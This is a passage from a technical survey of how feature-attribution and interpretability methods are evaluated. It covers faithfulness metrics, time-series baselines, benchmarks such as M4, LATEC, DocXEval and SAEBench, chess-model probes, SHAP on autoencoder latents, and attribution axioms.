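Faithfulness Estimate measures how closely the attribution scores match the changes in output when features are altered. Feature Ablation computes nearly the same thing, which the researchers suggest is why it scores very high on this metric. On Selectivity, the three methods' averages never differed by more than about 0.04 within a band. The two faithfulness metrics therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the methods really differ. Without a random attribution for comparison, it's also hard to say whether any of them did well on Selectivity.

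On the sensitivity scores, which measure robustness, LIME was the most stable in the worst case and usually far more stable than Kernel SHAP, but it had the lowest Faithfulness Estimate in every band. This may be partly because LIME and Kernel SHAP each used 200 altered copies of a case, too few to estimate 1,776 separate scores reliably. Pereira and colleagues also suspect that LIME's neighbourhood setting was a poor fit.

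They conclude that a dataset's complexity affects the quality of explanations more than the model's accuracy does. Their clearest evidence is a correlation of 0.71 between the number of features and the complexity score. But that score is an entropy, and its maximum is the logarithm of the number of features, so we would expect some correlation even if the explanations were equally good. The weak link between accuracy and explanation quality is less surprising, given cases like the misclassified husky.

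*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods for tabular data in a controlled benchmark and found that none was best under all conditions. It recommends that automated modelling tools show users how each method scored instead of choosing one by convention.

### Why zero is not blank

A time series, such as a heart recording, is an ordered list of measurements, and its features are usually the individual time points. Neighbouring points are related because of their order, unlike neighbouring columns in a table. Researchers commonly rescale each series to a mean of 0, but zero may still not be a neutral baseline value, because a run of zeros is a flat line, which can itself be evidence.

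Suppose a classifier sorts heart recordings into "normal rhythm" and "pause". Replacing a heartbeat with zeros creates a pause. If the recording was normal, the output for "normal" falls sharply, and the attribution that marked the heartbeat gets a high score. But if the recording already contained a pause, more zeros only raise the output for "pause", so even a perfect attribution scores close to zero.

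Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, looked for such differences between classes in four standard datasets. They trained two kinds of neural network on each and tested five attribution methods. They replaced up to half of the time points in steps of 2%, using zeros, local averages, two kinds of random noise, flipped signs, inverted values, or one of nine constants from −2 to 2. Their degradation score is the difference between the results of removing the least relevant points first and removing the most relevant first, the same idea as ABPC in the first section.

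They then subtracted a penalty for differences between classes. With two classes, whose average scores are $\text{DS}_0$ and $\text{DS}_1$, the adjusted score is

$$\text{DS}_c = \overline{\text{DS}} - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,|\text{DS}_1 - \text{DS}_0|.$$

They set $\alpha$ to 1. If both classes contribute equally many cases, the adjusted score is then simply the score of the worse class, which makes it possible to work out both from the published averages. These are the approximate figures for occlusion, with zeros as the replacement, on a network called InceptionTime:

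| Dataset | Average score | Worse class | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

On FordB, almost all of the average score comes from class 1. Class 0 scored close to zero with every named replacement, while scores for class 1 varied widely. The replacements with the highest average scores often had the largest differences between classes.

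Changing the constant helped only a little. For occlusion on FordB, the adjusted score rose from 0.015 with zeros to 0.039 with a constant of 0.5, but fell to −0.076 with −1. A negative score means that, for at least one class, removing the supposedly irrelevant points did more damage than removing the relevant ones.

Baer and colleagues suggest that networks learn to associate certain values with certain classes, as in the heart example. A class may also be defined by the absence of a pattern, which leaves nothing specific to remove, as with the "no check" positions in chess. In either case, a low score for one class doesn't prove that its attributions are bad. Baer and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each class and trying replacements that push the output towards different classes.

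### When the two kinds of metric disagree

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* by generating series in which they knew where the pattern was. Each series had 150 time points of random noise, with a raised level, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend added at a random position. The pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0 in four datasets, and twice as long (60 points rather than 30) in the other four.

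They scored attributions in two ways. The known-truth metric measured how well high attribution scores identified the points containing the pattern, with 0 for a random attribution and 1 for a perfect one. The perturbation metric was again the degradation score, with either zeros or Gaussian noise as the replacement values. Class 1 scored better on the known-truth metric in seven of the eight datasets, but class 0 scored better on the perturbation metric in six.

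The reversal could be large. For occlusion on one network, with waves of different strengths, the known-truth score was 0.31 for the weak waves and 0.68 for the strong ones. The degradation score, computed by replacing values with zeros, was 0.56 for the weak waves and 0.23 for the strong ones. Across individual series, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

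One possible cause is that every training series contained a pattern. When the test removes the pattern, the remaining noise belongs to neither class, but the network must still assign it to one. If it assigns the noise to class 1, removing the pattern will lower the output for class 0 and leave the output for class 1 high, however good the attributions are. The experiment did not test this explanation.

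Baer and colleagues conclude that a perturbation score doesn't reliably show whether an attribution has found the distinguishing pattern. Their results support this, but they don't show that the known-truth metric measures faithfulness better. That metric assumes the network used the whole pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that a network might use only part of it, such as the point where the level changes. In the datasets with patterns of different lengths, a network could identify the short ones by the ordinary noise that follows them. A faithful attribution would then mark points outside the pattern, and the known-truth metric would count them as errors.

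## Do rankings of attribution methods carry over between kinds of data?

Rankings alone cannot show why an attribution method places differently on two kinds of data. Suppose a method ranks first of six on photographs and fifth on film reviews. It may be less faithful on text, perhaps because one of its settings suits pixels better than words. The metric may also have stopped measuring faithfulness, perhaps because deleting a word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Or the method and the metric may both work as well as before, while four other methods work better on text.

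Researchers can tell the cases apart if they have a planted ground truth for both kinds of data. They can compare the method's attributions with that truth without using the metric. They can also give the metric attributions of known quality, such as a correct one, a half-correct one and a random one, and check whether it ranks them correctly.

| Method's agreement with the truth on text | Metric's ordering of the known attributions on text | Why the method ranks lower |
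|---|---|---|
| Falls | Correct | The method got worse |
| Stays the same | Wrong | The metric misjudged it |
| Falls | Wrong | Both may have contributed |
| Stays the same | Correct | Other methods work better on text |

*XAI-Units* (2025) provides half of this design by pairing synthetic datasets with models whose workings are fully known. It includes situations such as interacting features, which also occur in health care and finance. The experimental settings also have to match. The benchmark in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* keeps them consistent across four image collections (satellite pictures, food, objects and places), but this is much easier within vision than between images and text.

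### Photographs and film reviews

M4, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, covers 5,000 photographs and a set of film reviews, with nine image networks and five text networks. Two of its five metrics are MoRF and ABPC, the deletion scores defined in the first section. A third, infidelity, makes random changes $I$ to the input and compares the change in output that the attribution $\phi(x)$ predicts with the actual change:

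$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi(x) - \left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

Lower scores are better. The fourth metric, PScore, measures consensus. To compute it, researchers apply one attribution method to several models, average the results and measure how closely each attribution matches the average. A method that always marked the centre of the picture would produce the same map for every model and get a perfect score.

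The fifth, SynScore, has a planted ground truth. Li and colleagues painted patches on some of the training photographs and reversed their labels, so that a network could get them right only by using the patch. They then checked whether attributions marked the patch. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 1.000, Integrated Gradients 0.999 and SmoothGrad 0.998, compared with 0.078 for a random attribution. All three methods therefore work in an easy case, but their scores are too close to rank them.

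The correlations between the five metrics ranged from 0.58, between ABPC and consensus, to −0.59, between infidelity and consensus. Both extremes indicate agreement, because lower infidelity is better. Where metrics did not agree, their correlations were near zero, as for MoRF with consensus (−0.01) and with infidelity (−0.06). SynScore had a correlation of 0.37 with ABPC, 0.31 with MoRF and −0.08 with consensus. These correlations probably describe images only, because the published p-values fit a sample of 35, which is the number of model and method pairs the benchmark has for images. Including the text models would make 65 pairs.

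To compare methods, Li and colleagues standardised each metric within each model and added up the results, reversing the sign of infidelity. Five methods appear for transformers of both kinds. Two of them are versions of BT, which is designed for transformers, and Generic Attribution is another transformer method. Averaging the published scores over models gives:

| Method | Four image transformers | Five text transformers |
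|---|---|---|
| BT, head-wise | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| BT, token-wise | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| SmoothGrad | −1.0 | −4.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.7 | 1.1 |
| Generic Attribution | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| LIME | – | 1.3 |

Without LIME, the rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.10. Five methods are too few to make much of that number, but SmoothGrad clearly ranked differently, coming last on all five text models and on none of the image transformers. Li and colleagues suggest that the noise it adds to the numerical representations of words is hard to tune, which would be a failure of the method.

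The benchmark can't confirm this. Li and colleagues break down the scores for text models only by MoRF, ABPC and consensus, and they omit consensus for RoBERTa because its vocabulary differs from the other models'. SynScore is the only test that could have shown whether SmoothGrad failed to find the evidence, but it relies on patches painted on images, so the benchmark seems not to include it for text.

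LIME has the highest average score on text, but it relies on removing words, as the MoRF and ABPC metrics do. Li and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but add that LIME was also among the best on other metrics. They left LIME out of the image comparison because it would have scored superpixels while the other methods scored finer features. M4 therefore does not show whether LIME's success on text carries over to images.

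### Images, scans and point clouds

LATEC, a much larger benchmark by Klein and colleagues, applies 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics to images, 3D scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three network architectures for each type of data, making 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. To rank the methods on each metric, the researchers took each method's median score for every pair of a dataset and a network, then averaged these medians.

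Within one kind of data, the rankings changed little between datasets or architectures. The main exceptions were LRP and the class-activation methods, such as Grad-CAM. Between kinds of data, the rankings changed substantially. These are average ranks over the eleven faithfulness metrics, where 1 is best:

| Method | Images (17 methods) | Scans (17 methods) | Point clouds (14 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
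| LIME | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Occlusion | 9.3 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Gradient times input | 7.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.7 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Middle of the ranking | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.5 |

LIME ranked last on images but first on point clouds. There is good reason to think the method itself worked better on point clouds, where it had to estimate scores for only 16 clusters of points. Klein and colleagues found that on images and scans, LIME depended heavily on how they divided the input into features. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five methods on data with known explanations and found that quality fell as the number of features grew, especially for LIME. They also found that correlation between features affected quality more than the choice of method did.

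But the metrics changed too, because point clouds needed the substitutes for superpixels and blur described earlier. Klein and colleagues also dropped the three class-activation methods, so LIME had fewer competitors. They left out tests with synthetic ground truth because they wanted to compare methods with one another, not measure how faithful each one was. LATEC therefore can't show how much of LIME's rise came from the method and how much from the metrics.

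On scans, Faithfulness Correlation, Faithfulness Estimate and a related monotonicity metric ranked all 17 methods in exactly the same order, with LIME third and occlusion last. On images, the same metrics ranked occlusion second, third and fourteenth. The perfect agreement on scans looks more like the result of tied scores or a fault in the calculation than of similar formulas. Without these three metrics, LIME's average rank on scans worsens from 8.8 to 11.0, and that of Expected Gradients improves from 7.0 to 5.5.

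Average ranks can also hide large disagreements between metrics. On point clouds, raw attention and Expected Gradients both have an average faithfulness rank of 8.0. But raw attention, which uses a transformer's attention weights directly as scores, came first on infidelity and last on pixel flipping, region perturbation and deletion. Klein and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of ranks along with the average.

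The strongest evidence for transfer in LATEC is for Expected Gradients, also called Gradient SHAP. Klein and colleagues conclude that it was consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness, and recommend it as a first choice, particularly when a baseline value is hard to choose. This is well supported for images and scans. Its average robustness rank was 4.2 on images, the best of all 17 methods, and 5.3 on scans, the second best. On point clouds it was only average, with mean ranks of 7.5 for robustness and 8.0 for faithfulness among 14 methods. Gradient times input ranked above the middle for faithfulness on all three kinds of data, but not for robustness.

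All three kinds of data describe shapes in space, so even a perfect result would provide little evidence about text or tables. Klein and colleagues left out language because it has its own attribution methods and metrics, which they thought would make a comparison on this scale infeasible.

### The same photographs, different networks

A change of data usually means a change of network too. To isolate the effect of the network, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on the same 1,000 photographs with eight networks, one convolutional (ResNet-50) and seven based on transformers. They ranked the methods by the pointing game on each network. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. The networks also differed in size, from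 about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so architecture may not be the only cause.

LATEC's rankings held up well across architectures, and the apparent conflict with the 0.35 may come from the choice of metrics. LATEC's rankings cover many metrics but none for localisation, while the 0.35 comes only from the pointing game, which is a localisation metric. In both benchmarks, results for class-activation methods depend heavily on the architecture.

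Nishankar and colleagues also scored some of the methods by the share of attribution mass inside the object's exact outline. Comparing this score with the pointing game, which used a box around the object, helps separate failures of the metric from failures of the method. VarGrad, in the last two columns, measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the input.

| Network | Grad-CAM, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, box | VarGrad, outline |
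|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

The metric partly explains Grad-CAM's perfect scores on Swin-B and MobileViT-v2. The boxes cover 59% of the picture on average, so a blob of attribution near the centre will usually peak inside the box. Only about half of Grad-CAM's attribution is on the object.

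Grad-CAM's poor results on EfficientViT-B2 are more likely due to the method than to the network. Grad-CAM does badly on both versions, while VarGrad still finds the object, which suggests that the network uses the object. EfficientViT mixes information from the whole picture before the layer that Grad-CAM uses, and Nishankar and colleagues found that activity in this layer was spread much more evenly than in Swin-B. This evidence is indirect, since localisation doesn't measure faithfulness.

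They found a clearer failure in Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that gives each location its own weight. Write $D_2$ and $D_3$ for the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to the activation at that location, and $S$ for the sum of activations in the feature map. The weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{D_2}{2D_2 + S D_3}.$$

If $D_2$ is 1 and $S D_3$ is −1.9, the weight is 10. If $S D_3$ changes slightly to −2.1, the weight becomes −10. The researchers argue that such near-zero denominators are common when every part of the image can influence every other part directly, as in the transformer ViT-B/16.

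The researchers altered 100 photographs slightly and measured how much the attribution maps changed. On ViT-B/16, the median change was 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 2.03 for Grad-CAM++, and one photograph reached 523. On Swin-B, where attention is mostly local, both medians were 0.18. The two methods ran on the same code except for the formula for the weights, so the difference between their results can be traced to that formula without a planted ground truth.

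One metric in the benchmark, Faithfulness Correlation, also failed. It compares the attribution of random sets of pixels with the effect of removing them. Average scores ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, while scores for single photographs varied far more, and a statistical test found no evidence of a difference between the methods (p = 0.57). Each score used just 20 random sets of 224 pixels, with each set covering 0.45% of the picture. Removing so few pixels may barely affect the output, in which case the scores are mostly noise.

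### Documents that combine text and images

A scanned form or receipt contains words, their layout on the page and an image, so a single model can process several kinds of data at once. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) evaluated 13 attribution methods with 17 metrics on eight sets of documents. The tasks were to classify a document, label the words in it or answer a question about it. Two of the four models used only text and word order, one added layout, and one added both layout and the page image.

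Each kind of feature needed its own baseline value. Like Hase and colleagues, the researchers treated a larger drop in performance as a sign that inputs were off-manifold, so they chose the candidate values that reduced performance least. For the model that also used images, this favoured a mask token for words and an average image for patches. The rule may favour substitutes that remove little information, such as a slight blur.

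They then had to rank words and image patches together. They added up the scores within each word or patch and scaled down the totals for larger groups, so that size alone would not make a feature look important. But this can distort a deletion test. If a three-token word contributes 0.3 to the output and a one-token word contributes 0.1, both score 0.1 after scaling, although removing the longer word has three times the effect.

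Occlusion did best overall, with raw attention and Integrated Gradients also near the top. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and DeepLIFT ranked low on most metrics. In LATEC, by contrast, occlusion was only average for faithfulness, and gradient times input did well on all three kinds of data. Occlusion had an advantage here because the metrics used the same features and baseline values as the attribution methods. However, it also did well on complexity, where three of the four metrics don't remove features.

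Faithfulness Correlation also behaved differently here, agreeing strongly with the deletion scores after failing to separate methods on photographs. Saifullah and colleagues removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the features at a time, compared with 0.45% in the photograph benchmark, and the rankings were similar at all three levels. So the amount removed may affect this metric more than the kind of data does.

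Infidelity agreed with ABPC and consensus in M4, but on documents it gave nearly identical scores to every method except the two based on attention, and it did not correlate with the other faithfulness metrics. Since those metrics could distinguish the methods, infidelity itself probably failed. Saifullah and colleagues used a version that adds noise to a baseline input, so the change of formula may have caused this instead of the change of data.

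Monotonicity failed because its test gets harder to pass as the number of steps grows. The test restores features to a blank input, from least to most important, and gives a score of 1 only if the output rises at every step. If each step had an independent 95% chance of raising the output, an attribution would pass a ten-step test 60% of the time and a hundred-step test 0.6% of the time. Saifullah and colleagues restored 1% of the features at a time, and most scores were zero. The same metric could work on a ten-column table and be useless on a long document.

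*DocXEval* found broadly similar method rankings across its three tasks, which is some evidence that rankings carry over between tasks that use the same kind of data. It doesn't directly test whether they carry over from text to images, because it ranks text and image features together.

The three leading methods disagreed about which kind of feature mattered. In one collection of scanned documents, image patches made up as much as 80% of the top features according to raw attention. Occlusion also favoured the image, though less strongly, while Integrated Gradients gave most of the weight to text. Saifullah and colleagues recommend trusting occlusion because it scored best on faithfulness. A more convincing test would be to train a model on documents whose class depends only on one word, with the same page image for every class. A faithful attribution would then have to credit the text.

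## Do scores for a model's internal features have the same problem?

Attributions score parts of the input, but researchers use other methods to try to explain what happens inside the model. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from those activations, such as whether White still has a queen. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information.

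Probes need a fact to look for, while sparse autoencoders don't. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations $x$ as a sum of many learned directions $d_i$:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training penalises the autoencoder for using many directions at once, so most of the strengths $f_i(x)$ are zero for any one input. Researchers hope each direction will stand for one thing that people can understand. They call the $f_i$ "features" or "latents", and "latents" is clearer because these are not parts of the input.

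Scores for latents can also be hard to move between domains. Latents are neither pixels nor words, but evaluators still need to know what a latent could represent, and that depends on the domain.

### Matching units to labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored single units of image networks. Each unit they studied produces a map of how strongly it responds to each part of a picture. They gathered pictures in which people had labelled more than a thousand concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit $k$, they set a threshold that its response exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations. They then compared the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$, with the region labelled as concept $c$, $L_c(x)$, over the whole collection:

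$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this overlap is above 0.04. Each unit marks only 0.5% of the pixels in a collection, which limits its score for concepts that cover a large area. Suppose sky fills 20% of the pixels and a unit responds only to sky. Its IoU is 0.005/0.20, or 0.025, so it doesn't count as a sky detector. A unit that responds only to something filling 1% of the pixels can reach 0.5.

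The score also depends on the list of concepts. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted the automatic label for 71% in the last layer tested but only 37% in the first. Bau and colleagues explain that their collection had too few colours and textures to describe the early units. A unit that is easy to understand can therefore score badly because the collection has no label for what it detects.

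*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that a high score doesn't show that the network uses the unit to recognise the concept. A low score also doesn't show that the network lacks the concept. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, the number of matched concepts fell by 80%. The rotated layer held the same information, and a network that reversed the rotation would give the same outputs.

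The overlap formula works on text, but text has no equivalent of an image's labelled regions. Labels on a photograph add information that the pixel values don't give directly, such as where the lamp is. In a sentence, the easiest things to label are the words, which the model already receives. Parts of speech can also be labelled token by token, and *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) computes IoU over tokens. But irony or a change of topic has no clear boundaries, and nobody has a full list of such concepts.

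In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) replaced regions with whole inputs. Their language model judged whether one sentence follows from another, so they compared the sentence pairs that activated a unit with the pairs that contained a concept. The concepts were parts of speech, the 2,000 most common words, the amount of overlap between the two sentences, and combinations such as "sitting or sleeping".

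They then measured how accurate each model was on the inputs that activated each unit. Higher IoU went with higher accuracy in an image classifier (a correlation of 0.31) but with lower accuracy in the language model (−0.60). Mu and Andreas explain that a unit in the language model that can be described in a few words is probably relying on a shortcut, such as treating "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction. The score may describe the units correctly in both models, but a high value can't be taken as a sign of better accuracy in both.

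### Reading the board from a chess model

In a board game, unlike in text, a program can list every fact about where the pieces are. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used this to score sparse autoencoders on two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. The games were given only as lists of moves, but linear probes could recover almost the whole position from the models' activations.

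For chess, the list has 768 facts, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. The first score, coverage, measures whether single latents match single facts. Let $\phi_{i,t}$ be a detector that is on when latent $i$ exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum, and let $G$ be the list of facts. Then

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t}\; F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g).$$

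$F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the detector is right when it is on) and recall (what fraction of the true cases it finds).

The second score, board reconstruction, can use several latents to identify one fact. The researchers used 1,000 games to find the latents that indicate a fact with at least 95% precision. In 1,000 other games, they predicted that a fact was true whenever any of its latents was on, and computed $F_1$ for each board.

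Suppose four latents each respond to a white knight on f3, but each only alongside a different arrangement of pawns. If each finds a different quarter of the cases and makes no mistakes, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.25 and its $F_1$ is 0.4. Coverage for this fact is therefore 0.4, although the four latents together find the knight every time. This is why reconstruction scores were much higher than coverage:

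| What was scored | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Best autoencoder, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An appendix gives lower figures for the same chess facts (0.41 and 0.67), so the exact values are uncertain. Either way, the autoencoders missed information that the probes could find. But low coverage is not always a fault, because if the model treats a knight and a pawn formation as one unit, a faithful latent would too, and coverage would be lower.

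The scores also needed a control for easy guesses. Early in a game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so the position in the move list is almost enough to predict the board. An autoencoder trained on the chess model's first layer, which contains very little board information, scored 0.52 for reconstruction when pieces on their starting squares counted and 0.01 when they didn't. Karvonen and colleagues therefore excluded those pieces from the scores. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) found no equivalent control in the language-model benchmarks it reviewed.

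A second list covered strategic facts. The reconstruction score for whether the player to move still has a queen was 0.97 for the trained model, but it was 0.95 for the model with random weights, so the high score is little evidence of what the model learned. The best coverage for forks, in which one piece attacks two others, was only 0.38. But a linear probe scored only 0.68 on forks, so the model may not represent them clearly enough for any autoencoder to find.

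Karvonen and colleagues could make these checks because the rules of chess settle every fact on the list. But they chose the strategic facts themselves, and a latent that tracks some other idea adds nothing to the score. Language has no complete list of facts even at the simplest level of description, as chess does for piece placement. Without one, a low score could mean that the autoencoder failed, that the model never learned the concepts on the list, or that it represents the text using other concepts.

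### What SAEBench measures instead

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, replaced the board with eight metrics for autoencoders trained on language models:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict when a latent is active from a short description of it |
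| Sparse probing | How well a few latents predict a labelled concept, such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | How often a general latent ("starts with S") stays off because a more specific one has taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can move Paris to Japan in the model's answers but leave its language as French |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether switching off a few latents removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions |
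| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off the latents for one class harms only that class's probe |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biological knowledge and little else |

All but the first two need labelled concepts, so they cover only what someone has labelled. Sparse probing, for example, used 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets.

Most earlier work tried to improve loss recovered for a given number of active latents. Across more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, success on that measure did not reliably predict success on the others. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn coarse and fine concepts together, were slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability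 but worsened SCR for most designs.

This is good evidence against relying on reconstruction alone, but weaker evidence about practical usefulness, because most of the other metrics are also substitutes for real uses. Unlearning is the closest to a real use, but it could be tested on only one of the available question sets because the main model did too poorly on the others. Simpler methods also beat autoencoders on several of the tasks.

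Some of the substitutes don't work well either. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested three of the metrics on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, which served as the ground truth. Sparse probing scores correlated with how well an autoencoder had recovered those directions, at between 0.48 and 0.87 on the relevant tasks. At the standard setting of ten latents, TPP's correlation was −0.03. SCR's was higher (0.65), but it ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and with 500 latents its correlation fell to −0.64.

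On a real language model, SCR and TPP scores computed by switching off 500 latents got worse during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better. Chanin recommends dropping both metrics. They are two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka autoencoders did best, so that result is less certain than it first appeared.

### Does a readable concept matter?

A probe can show that information is present even if the model never uses it. In the earlier credit example, a probe could read "pays property tax" from a model that uses only the home-ownership column, because the two columns always agree.

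Pálsson and Björnsson measured how much this matters in Stockfish, whose neural network evaluates chess positions. They chose six concepts, including having the only queen, having the only pair of bishops, and having exactly five pawns on dark squares, a concept that should be useless. For each concept, they trained a network on data that excluded positions containing it. They then had this network play against the ordinary one and used the loss in playing strength as the measure of the concept's importance.

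They compared importance with the accuracy of three kinds of probe, and with the difference between that accuracy and the accuracy on another network:

| Probe | Accuracy on the ordinary network | Difference from the network trained without the concept | Difference from an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

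The numbers are correlations with importance. Accuracy alone predicts importance only moderately well, probably because some concepts can be decoded from whatever the network keeps of its input. Subtracting the accuracy on a network that was never exposed to the concept removes much of that effect. But with only six concepts, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the middle column meets that threshold, and the differences between the probes mean little.

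Like ROAR, this test requires retraining the network. It measures how much including a concept in training helps a network play, which may differ from how much the existing network relies on that concept.

A probe can also miss information that a network holds. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then restore it. As training went on, the restored positions showed more accurately whether White had a queen, so the 32 numbers must have carried that information. Only the neural-network probe detected this improvement. But a more powerful probe may learn to work out a concept that the model never does.

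### Shapley values for latents

Attribution methods can score latents as well as words or pixels. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on film reviews with GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model. They trained probes to predict sentiment from the latents and used SHAP to score each latent's contribution to the probe's output. They then increased each of 116 latents in turn and recorded how far GPT-2's preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. These are the correlations between the scores and the measured effects:

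| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |

SHAP was modestly useful for identifying which latents mattered but did not reliably show their direction. On the neural-network probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another much better (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

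SHAP's scores for a linear probe are exact, but they explain the probe's output, and the test measured GPT-2's output. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this test because they wanted to learn about the language model. A low correlation may therefore mean that the probe relies on different latents from GPT-2, and the results don't show that SHAP misdescribed the probes.

The way they averaged the scores probably also hid the direction. For the linear probe, latent $j$'s average score is

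$$\Phi_j = w_j\left(\bar{x}_j^{\text{test}} - \bar{x}_j^{\text{background}}\right),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight and the bars are averages over two sets of reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference between them is mostly chance, and so is the sign of the score. The weights don't have this problem, and they did predict direction. Scores for single sentences also did better than the averages, although their correlation with direction among active latents was still only 0.14 for the linear probe.

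Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change their sentiment and checked whether SHAP picked out the latents whose activation had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP scored a changed latent above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only word that carried sentiment, it did so 52% of the time, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion makes small changes to many latents. A latent that the deletion switched off may also score low because most latents are usually near zero, so SHAP gives it little credit for being off, much as a removal test gives an empty chess square no credit for being empty.

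## Are there criteria that hold for every kind of input?

Pixels, words, table columns and latents have little in common, so researchers have looked for criteria that don't mention the input. The main candidates are mathematical axioms, tests that scramble the model, a single formula covering many faithfulness metrics, and usefulness for a task. Researchers can define each one without naming a domain, but applying them is harder because someone still has to decide what a missing feature is, how large a change must be to count, or which task matters.

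### Axioms

An axiom is a property that an attribution method either has or lacks, whatever the data. Sarpong and Commey use axioms to compare whole families of methods. In the table, $b$ is the baseline input and $v(S)$ is again the output with only the features in $S$:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the difference between the real output and the baseline's output | $\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(b)$ |
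| Sensitivity | If the input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a score | If $x_j = b_j$ for all $j \neq i$ and $f(x) \neq f(b)$, then $\phi_i \neq 0$ |
| Implementation invariance | Models with the same output for every input get the same attributions | If $f(z) = g(z)$ for all $z$, then $\phi(f,x) = \phi(g,x)$ |
| Symmetry | Features that always add the same amount get the same score | If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for all $S$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$ |
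| Dummy | A feature that never adds anything gets zero | If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for all $S$, then $\phi_i = 0$ |
| Additivity | The scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores | $\phi(v + w) = \phi(v) + \phi(w)$ |

Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy completeness, symmetry, dummy and additivity together. Completeness means that the scores add up to $v$ for all features minus $v$ for none.

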